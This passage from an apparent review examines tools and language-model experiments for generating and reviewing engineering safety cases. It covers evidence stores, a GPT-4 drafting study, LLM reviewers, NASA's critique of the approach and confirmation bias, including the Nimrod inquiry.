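Varadarajan and colleagues recorded doubts throughout the ArduCopter case, mostly about inadequate justifications or claims that needed more evidence. Exposing these weaknesses was useful, but the researchers were looking for weaknesses in their own example and had no hand-built case for comparison. It is hard to tell how much the tool helped and how much the result came from a group of assurance experts reading carefully.

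### Filling patterns from a specification

*Computer-Aided Generation of Assurance Cases*, a 2023 workshop paper, takes a similar approach with more emphasis on generation. Experts record their knowledge in patterns for arguments and patterns for judging confidence in them. The framework fills in the patterns from the system's specification, then evaluates the resulting case using the available design and verification evidence.

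As with the battery pattern, a component with no test results still gets a claim. Here the missing evidence can also lower confidence in the case.

The paper reports that aerospace case studies illustrate the framework's effectiveness, efficiency and scalability. Efficiency and scalability describe how well the program handles large inputs. Both are useful, but someone still has to read the output, and a program that quickly generates a very large case may increase that work.

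Other demonstrations focus on connecting the stages. *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* uses the Evidential Tool Bus to pass evidence produced by the DesCert method through RACK to case-building tools, on an industrial aviation example. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), the same software runs an assurance workflow for automated driving and returns either a complete case or the step that failed. Reporting the failed step is more helpful than returning an unexplained partial case, because an engineer can go straight to the tool run or sub-goal that caused the problem.

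### A generated case for a remote-control car

Ramakrishna and colleagues demonstrated their 2020 generator on a small example, in which two remote-control cars drive around an indoor track, one behind the other. The follower has an emergency braking system, and the safety case has to show that the follower keeps a minimum distance from the leader.

The evidence store is a table of 14 claims about single modules, each with a type of evidence and some assumptions. One row says that the camera captures images of the leader at distances between 0.1 and 1 metre, assuming enough light. A human expert writes the top claim. The tool then looks for evidence that directly supports it. If it finds none, it uses diagrams of the car's design to see which components the function depends on, and creates a sub-goal for each. It repeats this until every branch ends in evidence, reusing any branch it has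 already finished. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

```
The follower keeps a safe distance
    It detects the car ahead
        The camera works                      (tests)
    It measures the distance
        The lidar works                       (tests)
    Its braking manager works
        It measures the distance              (reused)
        It knows its speed, wheel slip
        and position                          (tests)
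```

If the tool reaches a goal it can't support, it marks the goal as "orphaned", and the safety claim fails until someone supplies evidence. This exposes a gap that someone writing the case by hand might pass over.

But the tree has a more serious gap that the tool doesn't mark. It lists components that emergency braking needs, but working components don't guarantee that the car stops in time. None of the 14 claims covers the follower's stopping distance. Ramakrishna and colleagues reason that the minimum distance leaves enough time to brake, so the argument's most important step depends on the choice of that distance. A complete set of branches, each ending in a test, makes this gap easy to overlook.

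The tool depends little on what people write in the top claim. As printed, the claim's formula has the inequality reversed, so it requires the distance between the cars to be at most the minimum. This is probably a misprint, but the tool expands a goal by following links between components, so it would apparently build the same tree from either version.

The confidence scores have a similar problem. An expert scores the attributes of each component, for example 0.8 for the lidar's precision within 3 metres and 0.5 between 6 and 12 metres. The scores then move up the tree. A goal that needs all its branches gets the lowest of their scores, and a goal that needs only one gets the highest. Ramakrishna and colleagues consider two situations, one with the leader stationary and one with it moving, and join them with "or", so the top goal would get the higher of the two scores. Yet they say the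 claim needs sufficient evidence in both situations, since a follower that brakes well behind a parked car may still hit a moving one. Joining the situations with "and" would give the top goal the lower score, which is more cautious.

Much of the process was not yet automated in 2020. An expert linked evidence to components, decided when it was sufficient and evaluated the case by hand. Ramakrishna and colleagues present lower cost as a hypothesis, which is fair for a first illustration on a toy car.

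### Waymo's assessment by human judgement

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also works upward from evidence, but to judge a case that people have already written. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how assessors score each claim for procedural support, meaning that the company has properly specified a process, and for implementation support, meaning that it can show it followed the process. The assessors give each piece of evidence a separate score for its status.

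A company might claim that staff who assist its cars remotely receive training before their first shift. A written training procedure would give the claim procedural support, and attendance records would give it implementation support. A company with an excellent procedure but few records would score well on the first and badly on the second. An evidence store might link both documents to the claim without distinguishing the two kinds of support.

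Good scores, whether for single claims or in aggregate, don't show that the claims together establish that the car is safe. Schnelle and colleagues say the method, which is part of Waymo's wider Case Credibility Assessment, is "not conclusive on its own". According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), the wider assessment also works from the top down, checking whether the arguments are suitable and reasonable. Its bottom-up part checks whether the evidence is representative and applicable. For example, a thousand hours of driving in dry weather would be real, correctly linked evidence but would provide little support for a claim about safety in snow. RACK could find the link, but someone would have to notice the mismatch in weather or write a rule in advance to check for it.

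Human scoring is slow, and two assessors may disagree, which is the problem DARPA wanted to solve. Waymo provides detailed scoring tables, which may reduce the disagreement, and uses the results mainly for internal decisions about what to improve. The two approaches could be combined, with queries finding missing or outdated records so that assessors can focus on the quality of the remaining evidence.

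### What the tools' authors can and can't demonstrate

A demonstration by a tool's authors is good evidence of feasibility. RACK can hold output from many tools, CLARISSA can generate parts of a case from reusable theories, and the 2020 generator's method can trace a braking claim down to sensor tests. A demonstration can also show how much of a system or an argument the tool handles, and sometimes how long it takes.

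A demonstration can't show that the tool helps anyone make better safety decisions. The researchers choose the system, prepare the data and usually know what the finished case should look like. Without a comparison, a reader can't tell whether certifiers would have reached the same decision from ordinary documents. Missed hazards are even harder to measure, because counting them requires a list of hazards from another source. If a tool finds evidence for all 50 recorded hazards, the result looks the same whether the system has 50 hazards or 60.

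Researchers could test whether generated safety cases help certifiers by planting faults in a real project's records, such as a deleted hazard, a test result from an old software version and a test that doesn't match its requirement. One group of certifiers would receive the generated case and another the usual documents, and the researchers would compare the faults each group found and the time it took. The generated case would probably help certifiers find the old test result, but it might make the deleted hazard harder to notice if a tidy and apparently complete case discouraged them from looking further.

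The closest thing to evidence from real use comes from Lockheed Martin. In *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production*, Castillo-Effen and Traub (2026) report on ArcCert, a tool suite that grew out of DARPA-backed work. In pilot projects, ArcCert took in software artifacts largely automatically and built assurance cases during development, for certification against standards including DO-178. Users reported that preparing for certification took less time and effort and that they communicated better with the certification authorities. Castillo-Effen and Traub call these results preliminary and give no figures in their summary of them.

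Traub has been authorised to approve software on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration for 25 years and has led about 100 software reviews and audits. He also works for Lockheed Martin, so his involvement does not replace an independent evaluation. The reported benefits concern preparation and communication. A team could prepare for certification faster and still miss the same hazards as before.

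## Experiments with language models that draft safety cases

A language model takes in ordinary documents and produces ordinary sentences, so it doesn't need the preparation that an evidence store such as RACK requires. Researchers have also published more measurements of language models than of the tools described so far, but most of the drafting experiments measure how closely a draft resembles a case that somebody else wrote.

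### From a prompt to an argument

The prompt usually contains the rules of GSN, along with the system description and any pattern or example. A search program may add extracts from the project's documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes the argument as text, with a label for each goal, strategy and solution. A person or another program then checks the format, such as whether every label is unique, and the meaning, such as whether the sub-goals support the goal above them.

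Take the untested drone requirement R4, that the drone must return home after losing the radio link. A database query or a filled pattern would leave the gap visible. A language model that someone has asked for a complete safety case might write this:

```
G4      The drone returns home after losing the radio link
  S4      Argument over flight tests of link loss
    G4.1    The drone returned home in every link-loss test
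      Sn4.1   Flight test report FT-017: 40 of 40 runs passed
```

The branch is correctly formatted, but it cites a report, FT-017, that does not exist. The report would support the claim if it were real, so a check of format and meaning would pass the branch. The model produced text typical of this point in a safety case, and published safety cases usually cite tests that passed. Someone has to look for FT-017 in the project's records to find the problem.

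Even if FT-017 exists, it might not be enough evidence. The report could record 31 successes in 40 runs, and a reader would usually have to open it to find that out.

### The GPT-4 experiments

The first experiments with GPT-4 appear to be in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), by a group at York University in Toronto (not the University of York, where GSN began). The group first tested GPT-4 on the rules of GSN, then had it generate 32 safety cases and compared them with two published ones.

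Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared safety cases generated by GPT-4 with three reference cases, including one for a car's lane management system. Sequence matching and BLEU count words or characters that the generated and reference texts share in the same order. Cosine similarity turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Each generated case was also rated for how reasonable it was. Sivakumar found moderate accuracy and high semantic similarity, but warned that GPT-4 can invent content and give a different answer each time.

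The same group later gave the models more structure by having GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o fill in argument patterns that the researchers had written as formal rules, as described in *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The group turned this method into an online tool, SmartGSN, and in 2025 applied it to the automotive sector. That work included a case for the part of the Baidu Apollo self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. The hand-made Apollo case has 38 elements, which makes it larger than the 2023 reference cases but far smaller than a case for a real aircraft. It is also more recent, so the models are less likely to have seen it in training.

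Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared the Toronto group's generated cases with their references box by box:

| | 2023 cases | Pattern-filled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Generated cases / reference cases | 32 / 2 | 185 / 5 |
| Average boxes, reference | 11.5 | 24.2 |
| Average boxes, generated | 16.2 | 17.1 |
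| Cosine similarity | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Node recall | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Link F1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Node recall is the share of reference boxes that have a match in the generated case. Link F1 combines the share of generated links that appear in the reference with the share of reference links that appear in the generated case. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the models capture content more reliably than structure.

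The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. As printed, the formula for node recall pairs each reference box with a different generated box and sets no minimum similarity, so a draft with enough boxes would score close to 1 whatever the boxes contained. The results fit this. The 2023 drafts have more boxes than their references and score 0.99, while the pattern-filled drafts have 71% as many boxes as their references and score 0.75. The cosine scores, which do compare the text, are very low.

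The link scores have a different problem. The original datasets contained only the text of the generated boxes, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add the links three years later. A low score could reflect either a poor argument in the original experiment or poor linking by GPT-4o.

### Why similarity doesn't measure soundness

The details that decide whether a safety claim is true are often a small part of the text. Suppose a reference case for the drone has the claim "the drone returns home when the battery falls below 30%", and a draft has "below 3%". The sentences differ by one character, so almost any text measure will give the draft a high score, but a drone that turns back at 3% will probably crash. A made-up report number also looks almost identical to a real one.

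A sound draft can also score badly. If the reference is organized by type of failure and the draft by phase of flight, few boxes or links will match, although both arguments may be good. If the reference omits ice on the propellers, a draft that includes it will lose points for the extra branch.

Similarity to a reference case is a useful measure when a model has to fill in a fixed pattern with data from a table, because there is one correct output and a comparison will show where the model departed from it. But an ordinary program can do this task without inventing anything. A language model is most useful when the information is in prose and several different arguments would be acceptable, and a single reference case is least informative in those conditions.

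### Adding a formal check

*Trusta* also reports similarity scores of 50–80% between human cases and drafts by ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2. Its more interesting feature is a check that doesn't need a human case to compare against. The language model suggests how to divide a goal into sub-goals, then translates each one into a formula. The user can edit the sub-goals and the formulas. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, then checks whether the sub-goals are enough to establish the goal.

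For example, suppose a warehouse vehicle must stop within 1.2 metres of detecting a person. The model proposes two sub-goals:

```
Goal:        reaction_distance + braking_distance <= 1.2
Sub-goal 1:  reaction_distance <= 0.5
Sub-goal 2:  braking_distance  <= 1.0
```

The solver looks for a case in which both sub-goals are true and the goal is false. It immediately finds one, in which 0.5 metres of reaction distance and 1.0 metre of braking distance add up to 1.5 metres. This example shows the engineer why the argument fails. A person reading the diagram could miss the problem because each sub-goal looks reasonable on its own. Trusta's developers report that it quickly found similar subtle problems in several industrial case studies.

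If the engineer changes the second limit to 0.7 metres, the argument passes. As with the tools that derive a case by rules, a person still has to compare the formulas with the English and check the premises, because the solver cannot detect, for example, that a braking test cited as evidence was never run.

### Agents that search the project's documents

More recent systems let the model look for evidence itself. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an agent, a language model that can use tools repeatedly, on PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitoring system made by a small company. The company has to assess its own product against the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so the cases are about security.

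The agent receives one legal requirement and a product description of under 1,800 characters. It searches the company's design documents, test reports and audit records, using the results to adjust each next search. When it decides it has enough evidence, it writes a case in CAE form. It is instructed to base claims on evidence and to state gaps openly. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, ran on local computers so that confidential documents never left them.

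The agent wrote 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of their 356 evidence nodes, 307 (86%) cited an artifact. Citing artifacts is a large improvement on asking a model to write from memory, because it gives a reviewer sources to check. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that the figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The 307 references pointed to 42 distinct sources, of which only 22 had a file extension, so some may be hard to trace to a particular document.

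The other 49 nodes had no citations. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat them as a useful sign of gaps in the company's documentation, but the agent may also have missed a document that exists, or written an evidence node simply because the format called for one. Someone would have to search for the missing documents by hand to tell these explanations apart.

An agent's own findings can also serve as evidence. Some development teams now have agents check a code repository for security flaws before each release. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) proposes that a finding should count as assurance evidence only if someone has tied it to a specific claim, a configuration, a time window and the decision it will inform. If an agent finds no flaws on Monday and the model's supplier routes requests to a different model on Tuesday, Monday's result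 is still a true record, but it no longer shows what the current agent would find. The proposed system stores each claim as a versioned tree with evidence at the bottom, and recalculates the result when the evidence, the model or the policy changes. This extends provenance to the language model itself, which matters because the same prompt can produce different results on different days.

### Can a classifier recognise a generated case?

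Ikhwantri and Marijan compared drafts with references and also trained classifiers to tell human-written safety cases from generated ones. They represented each case as a graph, with boxes as nodes and arrows as links, and used graph neural networks, which combine the text of each box with information from the boxes connected to it. They report an F1 of about 0.94 in their summary and between 0.96 and 0.98 for the four standard networks in their detailed results. They attribute the classifiers' performance to differences in how human-written and generated cases arrange their links.

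F1 can make a classifier look better than it is when most of the test cases belong to one group. The test set had 61 generated cases and 11 human ones, so a program that always answered "generated" would be right 85% of the time and have an F1 of about 0.92. Accuracy makes the comparison clearer. The two best networks classified about 70 of the 72 cases correctly, compared with 61 for that program, so they clearly learned something.

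The classifiers may not have learned what a language model's argument looks like. Of the 46 human-written cases in the full dataset, 39 came from a single collection about drones, which uses a different tree format and covers one requirement per case. None of the generated cases came from that collection. If the test set has the same mix, about nine of its 11 human-written cases are from the drone collection. A classifier that recognised only that collection, and labelled everything else as generated, would also get about 70 out of 72 right.

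Linking patterns may not explain the result, for two further reasons. GPT-4o added the links to the generated cases in a separate step, and Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that the networks might be detecting traces of the prompt used in that step. They also analyzed which inputs mattered and found that the networks relied more on the text in the boxes than on the links between them.

A second experiment gives better evidence that generated and human cases differ in structure. The researchers trained networks to predict which boxes in a human case should be linked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best network scored 0.86 after training on human cases and 0.67 after training on generated ones. Generated links were a poor guide to human links, although GPT-4o's separate linking step and the different collections could also explain part of this.

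These results don't measure quality. The generated cases might be better, worse or equally good even if a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. Ikhwantri and Marijan say they use the networks to analyse structure, not to judge arguments. They suggest flagging generated cases for closer human inspection. This is reasonable if a case's author hasn't disclosed using a model, but a company that records how it made each document would not need the classifier.

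### Language models as reviewers

If drafts are easy to produce and expert reviewers are scarce, developers will want to automate the review as well. Yu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four hand-made cases, three about safety and one about security, against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether the argument is understandable, whether its structure is valid, whether it is expressed fully enough, and whether its premises are convincing. With three prompt styles and five runs each, this produced 960 reviews.

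The models gave the cases average scores between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (completely flawed). Their scores matched about as often as chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure treats a 2 and a 3 as a complete disagreement, so it probably exaggerates the differences, but a developer would still learn little about one model's score from another's.

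There was no list of correct answers, so one of the researchers rated all the reviews by hand, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. The best results generally came from prompts with step-by-step instructions and one worked example. These are the averages over the four criteria, where 1 is best:

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
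| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models scored much better for informativeness than for usefulness. Their explanations of problems were clear and detailed, but many of the problems weren't worth raising. For example, some criticisms were that cases relied on outside documents, which the researchers hadn't supplied but the project's engineers would have had.

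One of the cases, for a pump that delivers painkillers, shows both the benefit and the risk. It claims that the design prevents overinfusion, which means giving the patient too much of the drug, but offers no support for this. DeepSeek-R1 found the gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash found it too, but also wrongly reported that a second claim, about underinfusion, had no support. The case used the label G3 for both claims, which apparently caused the error.

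All four models sometimes invented problems, missed duplicate labels, and overlooked claims that the author had marked as unfinished. Developers have since released stronger models, so the error rates are out of date. But missing an unfinished claim is a serious failure for a reviewer, and an ordinary program can find every one by checking for the mark.

### When the drafter and the reviewer make the same mistakes

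A second check is most valuable when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose ten claims in a draft are wrong and a reviewer misses two of them. A second reviewer who also misses one error in five would leave 0.4 errors on average if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. If both overlook the same kinds of error, the two wrong claims remain even though the developer has two favourable reviews.

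Language models can share errors, partly because they train on much of the same public text, including the same published safety cases. If a hazard rarely appears in those cases, the model drafting a new case may omit it, and a reviewing model may not detect the omission. The disagreement that Yu and colleagues measured doesn't rule out shared errors, because two models can give a case different marks and still miss the same unfinished claim.

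Invented evidence is even harder to detect. A reviewing model that sees only the text of the drone case can't check whether report FT-017 exists. No reviewer, however capable, could do so from the text alone, so the remedy is to give the reviewer access to the records.

The evaluation method for the wildfire system carries a related risk. Ikhwantri and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether evidence supports a claim, using the cases the agent had written. They labelled a pair "supported" if the agent had placed the evidence under the claim, and labelled pairs of evidence and unrelated claims "not supported". If the agent had cited the company's password policy as evidence that software updates are encrypted, for example, the second model would have learned to accept that mistake.

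Ikhwantri and colleagues tested the second model on an independent auditor's records for three requirements that were not in its training data, and it reached an accuracy of 0.88. This is better evidence than agreement with the agent would be, but the test had no more than 30 pairs and concerned the same product. One different answer would change the accuracy by three or four percentage points.

### NASA's critique

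Graydon and Lehman, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for scientific support for the growing interest in these tools. Slides summarising their report, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), describe 14 works. Seven proposed generating arguments, and the rest mainly concerned finding reasons for doubt or translating arguments into formal logic. Only eight of the 14 studied whether the method was effective.

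Some of these studies quizzed a model on notation, such as whether a parent element can have several children. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals, and that knowing how to draw an argument is different from knowing whether an aircraft is safe. Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce something a person had written. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. The examples were also small academic ones that lacked most of what aviation standards require. They conclude that there is no evidence that the models' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

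They also argue that a language model produces text without regard to whether it is true. One of their examples is an AI-generated search summary about safety cases for "PES", which probably stood for programmable electronic systems. The summary gave a fair outline of a safety case but applied it to masks, gloves and body suits, apparently confusing PES with personal protective equipment. An engineer would notice that mistake immediately, but an incorrect valve failure rate would be much harder to spot.

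Human review is the usual safeguard proposed for model-drafted safety cases, but Graydon and Lehman argue that supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and that nobody has measured how well people do it. A draft could make the necessary thinking easier to skip. An engineer has to work out how a vehicle stops in order to write its braking argument, but may approve a draft after asking only whether it sounds right. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that a model would save much effort, since most of the work is thinking and a model mostly saves typing.

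This argument is strong against the surveyed studies but less conclusive about the technology, because people also write poor safety cases. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether AI would do better. Bloomfield, who also worked on CLARISSA, suggests that engineers must justify using AI for now but may one day have to justify not using it. He also distinguishes cases that are good because people struggled over them from cases that are good despite the struggle. In the first kind, the effort itself produces the understanding, so a tool that removes the effort could make the case worse. Removing effort spent on formatting and finding documents does no harm.

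### Requiring every evidence node to match a real record

Some developers of engineering tools accept most of NASA's warnings but still expect to save time. In *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*, Kirilenko (2025) argues that a model can usefully draft safety cases if every item links to evidence that an engineer can trace and rerun. Ordinary software would first sort the test results and code analysis. A restricted model would then describe the selected results, other checks would look for anything the model had added, and a qualified person would approve the final argument. Kirilenko is chief product officer at Parasoft, which sells testing tools and would benefit if customers worked this way.

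The proposal deals well with invented tests because a program could look up FT-017, fail to find it and reject the node before any engineer saw it. If the program also copied the result directly from the record, the language model could still write fluent text around it but could not change 31 successes to 40.

Checking that cited records exist does less to verify the rest of the argument. A node can cite a real report that has little to do with its claim, and the steps between claims have no records to look up. Requiring every node to cite something could even encourage a model to attach the closest available document. The tool would need to let the model leave a goal open, and engineers would need to treat an open goal as a useful result.

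The time savings are also unproven. Kirilenko says they are "very real" but gives no measurements, and advises customers to subtract the time spent on review from the time saved on sorting. A fair comparison would time the whole job and count the errors left at the end. It should also include engineers who work without a model but with good argument patterns and checklists, an alternative that Graydon and Lehman suggest. If those engineers did just as well, there would be little reason to accept the risk of invented evidence.

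## Whether working from evidence reduces confirmation bias

An engineer who writes a safety case by hand chooses which records to cite, and usually works for the company that wants approval. A tool that builds the case from a project's records can remove some of that choice. How much this helps depends on where the bias enters, because bias can affect which tests the team ran and which results it kept, as well as which records someone cites and how they interpret them.

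### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson of MIT is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. As Hawkins summarises her objection, writers start by assuming that the system is safe enough, look for evidence that supports this, and tend to ignore evidence against it. Writing the case after the system is finished makes this worse, because there is then more pressure to show that the system is safe.

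Confirmation bias can skew a safety case without anyone lying. Suppose an engineer has to show that a drone can land with one motor out. They search the test archive for successful motor-out landings, find six reports and cite all six accurately. They never search the repair records, which include two drones that customers returned after failed landings. The case contains no false statements, and a reviewer who checks the six reports will find nothing wrong.

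Leveson has also suggested that a safety case draws the regulator into the developer's way of thinking, when the regulator ought to be an adversary. Rae and Ladkin (2014) discussed this in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft work on behalf of the US regulator don't suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in civil aerospace and under safety-case rules. They saw no difference in how assessors approached the two and no sign of systematic bias.

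These are one side's observations from experience, and they mostly concern whether safety cases are worse than other forms of certification. Assessors could be equally biased under both. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* also objects to the term "confirmation bias", on the grounds that it originally described people who act on a belief and then hold it more strongly because the world seems to fit it. That history may be right, but the repair records in the drone example would still be missing from the safety case.

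### What the Nimrod inquiry found

The RAF lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The safety case was finished in March 2005, 18 months before the accident. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

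The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, although the records contained reasons for doubt. In a later speech at the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. People knew about the leaks but had come to see them as normal. A tool could have put every leak report into the safety case, but someone would still have had to recognize the reports as a warning.

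The inquiry also found that BAE Systems, the main contractor, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. A database query finds this kind of gap immediately, and an automatic count on the first page of the case might have made it harder to overlook. The count would have helped only if the people who accepted the case had been willing to reject it because of that number.

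One of the inquiry's criticisms was that the Nimrod safety case was "archaeological", because the work consisted largely of locating old design data and other historical documents. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the task was to show from these documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps. This criticism applies directly to generating safety cases from records, because a tool that searches an archive for support for a given claim would do the same job faster.

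Haddon-Cave found similar problems in a significant proportion of the Ministry of Defence's safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists excessive length and a failure to concentrate on major hazards among them. Automatic generation could make both worse, because adding more pages takes almost no effort.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case shows that a large and expensive safety case can fail badly. It is less useful for measuring confirmation bias, because the inquiry also found poor planning, rushed work and factual errors, which could have caused even a team with no prior belief about the aircraft to miss hazards.

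### What researchers have measured

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports an experiment on whether engineers' notation influences the structure of their argument. Hobbs, who works on safety at the operating-system maker BlackBerry QNX, later cited this work as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, since an analyst using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. This supports Leveson's concern, but a change in an argument's structure does not show that the analyst missed a hazard.

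Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, asked people who work with safety cases. They invited 45 and interviewed nine, including developers, safety analysts, academics and two assessors from a US certifying agency. The participants then rated the benefits and challenges they had described, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important):

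| Benefit | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Communicates the safety argument | 3.86 |
| Frames thinking about safety | 3.86 |
| Covers new systems that lack regulations | 3.71 |
| Easy to engage with | 3.14 |

These averages are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven people gave ratings. With seven raters, an average would move by 0.14 if one person changed a score by one point.

Cheng and colleagues include confirmation bias under a challenge they call "too flexible", meaning that a manufacturer can overlook or omit aspects of safety. Participants ranked this challenge sixth of seven, although all seven averaged above 3. The top two were navigating large safety cases and keeping them current as software changes. This suggests that engineers have good reasons to want better tools even if the tools do nothing about bias. The ranking is weak evidence of how common bias is, because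 people are bad at judging what they have failed to notice.

There is also little evidence on whether safety cases work. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found almost no serious research on whether engineers would improve safety more by putting the same effort into something else. The main earlier study relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and colleagues add that the lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases are ineffective, since companies rarely share them and controlled studies are expensive.

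Like Bloomfield, they point out that automation could remove work that helps engineers understand their system. For example, one analyst Cheng and colleagues interviewed said that documenting an argument made him notice his assumptions and ask whether he had evidence for them.

### The case for generating from evidence

The strongest argument for generation is that unfavourable results enter the safety case by default. In the motor-out example, a tool connected to both the test archive and the repair records would include the two failed landings along with the six successes. The engineer could still argue that the failures don't matter, perhaps because those drones had an older motor, but would have to do so where a reviewer could see it.

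Generation also makes some omissions visible. In the battery example, the generated case has an empty box for overcharging, which someone writing by hand could leave out. Because the tool applies the same rule to every hazard, the author can't demand less evidence for the hazards that are hardest to support.

A tool that does the clerical work may also help indirectly, by giving engineers more time to look for hazards. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. The benefit would disappear if managers cut the saved time from the schedule.

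*Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, describes a tool designed to catch omissions. The tool generates arguments that a team's development plan complies with a standard. First, it compares the evidence the plan should contain with the evidence it does contain and lists anything missing. An engineer then corrects the plan and runs the check again.

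The demonstration concerns software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. The tool checks whether the people in each role have the required skills, and three roles pass. The control engineer's record lacks a university degree and experience with Linux and two engineering programs, and the team leader's record contains no evidence of any skills. Someone writing the argument by hand might have stated that "qualified staff will carry out the work" without noticing either gap.

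However, the engineer can clear a gap by adding the missing certificate or by writing a reason for leaving it out. Some reasons are legitimate, such as another team member knowing Linux. But the check matches the plan against a list, so someone still has to judge whether the reason is good.

People also compiled the list. The space standard didn't specify which skills each role needs, so Ul Muram and colleagues took the architect's skills from a railway standard and the other roles' skills from industrial requirements. They describe the resulting arguments as free from the fallacies, but this is true only in the sense that every item on the list has an entry. They leave detecting ignored counter-evidence, which is closer to Leveson's concern, to future work.

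### Agreeing on the argument first

In *421: Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an episode of the podcast Embedded, Hobbs says that engineers must put the argument together before they look for evidence, "otherwise you get confirmation bias". His team shows the argument, without evidence, to everyone with a stake in the decision and asks whether they would be convinced if the evidence existed. The team starts collecting evidence only after everyone agrees.

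He demonstrates confirmation bias with a number game. He shows people the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to find the rule behind it by guessing further numbers. The rule is that each number must be larger than the last. Most people try 12, 14 and 16, learn that all three fit, and wrongly announce that the rule is even numbers. They discover the real rule when somebody tries a number such as 137.

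The game shows that a case generated from complete records can still be biased. Suppose a tool received a complete log of the first eight numbers, all even and all marked correct. It could use every record and still build a well-supported case that the rule is even numbers. The bias would have come from the players' earlier choice of which numbers to try.

Leveson and Hobbs give compatible advice, though they appear to blame opposite starting points. Leveson objects to searching selectively for support once a conclusion has been chosen, while Hobbs objects to deciding how much evidence is enough after seeing what is available. A team could avoid both problems by agreeing on an argument pattern before testing begins, then having a tool fill it with all the relevant results, including unfavorable ones. Writing the pattern after seeing the results brings back the problem Hobbs describes.

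### Nine passes out of ten

A constructed example shows how much choice remains after a tool takes over the writing. Engineers want to claim that a drone returns home on low battery in any permitted weather. They run ten tests. The drone passes nine in light wind and fails the tenth, in strong wind. All ten results are in the evidence store, and the tool decides whether to support the claim by applying a rule that someone wrote:

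| Rule | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| At least one test passed | Supported |
| At least 90% of tests passed | Supported |
| At least 95% of tests passed | Blocked |
| All tests passed | Blocked |

Each of these rules might be reasonable for some system, but choosing one after seeing the results is a problem. An engineer who expected the drone to pass may sincerely believe that 90% is a sensible threshold, and the finished case will show only that the drone met it.

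None of these rules can detect a hazard that nobody recorded, such as false compass readings near steel bridges. If somebody had recorded the hazard but planned no tests for it, the rule "at least one test passed" would block the claim about it, but the rule "all tests passed" would support it, because no test had failed.

The engineers also chose which tests to run. If they had flown all ten in light wind, the drone would probably have passed them all and met every rule. An "all tests passed" rule may even discourage difficult tests, since an extra test can block the claim but can't strengthen it. The team might then test less in strong wind, where it most needs to know how the drone behaves.

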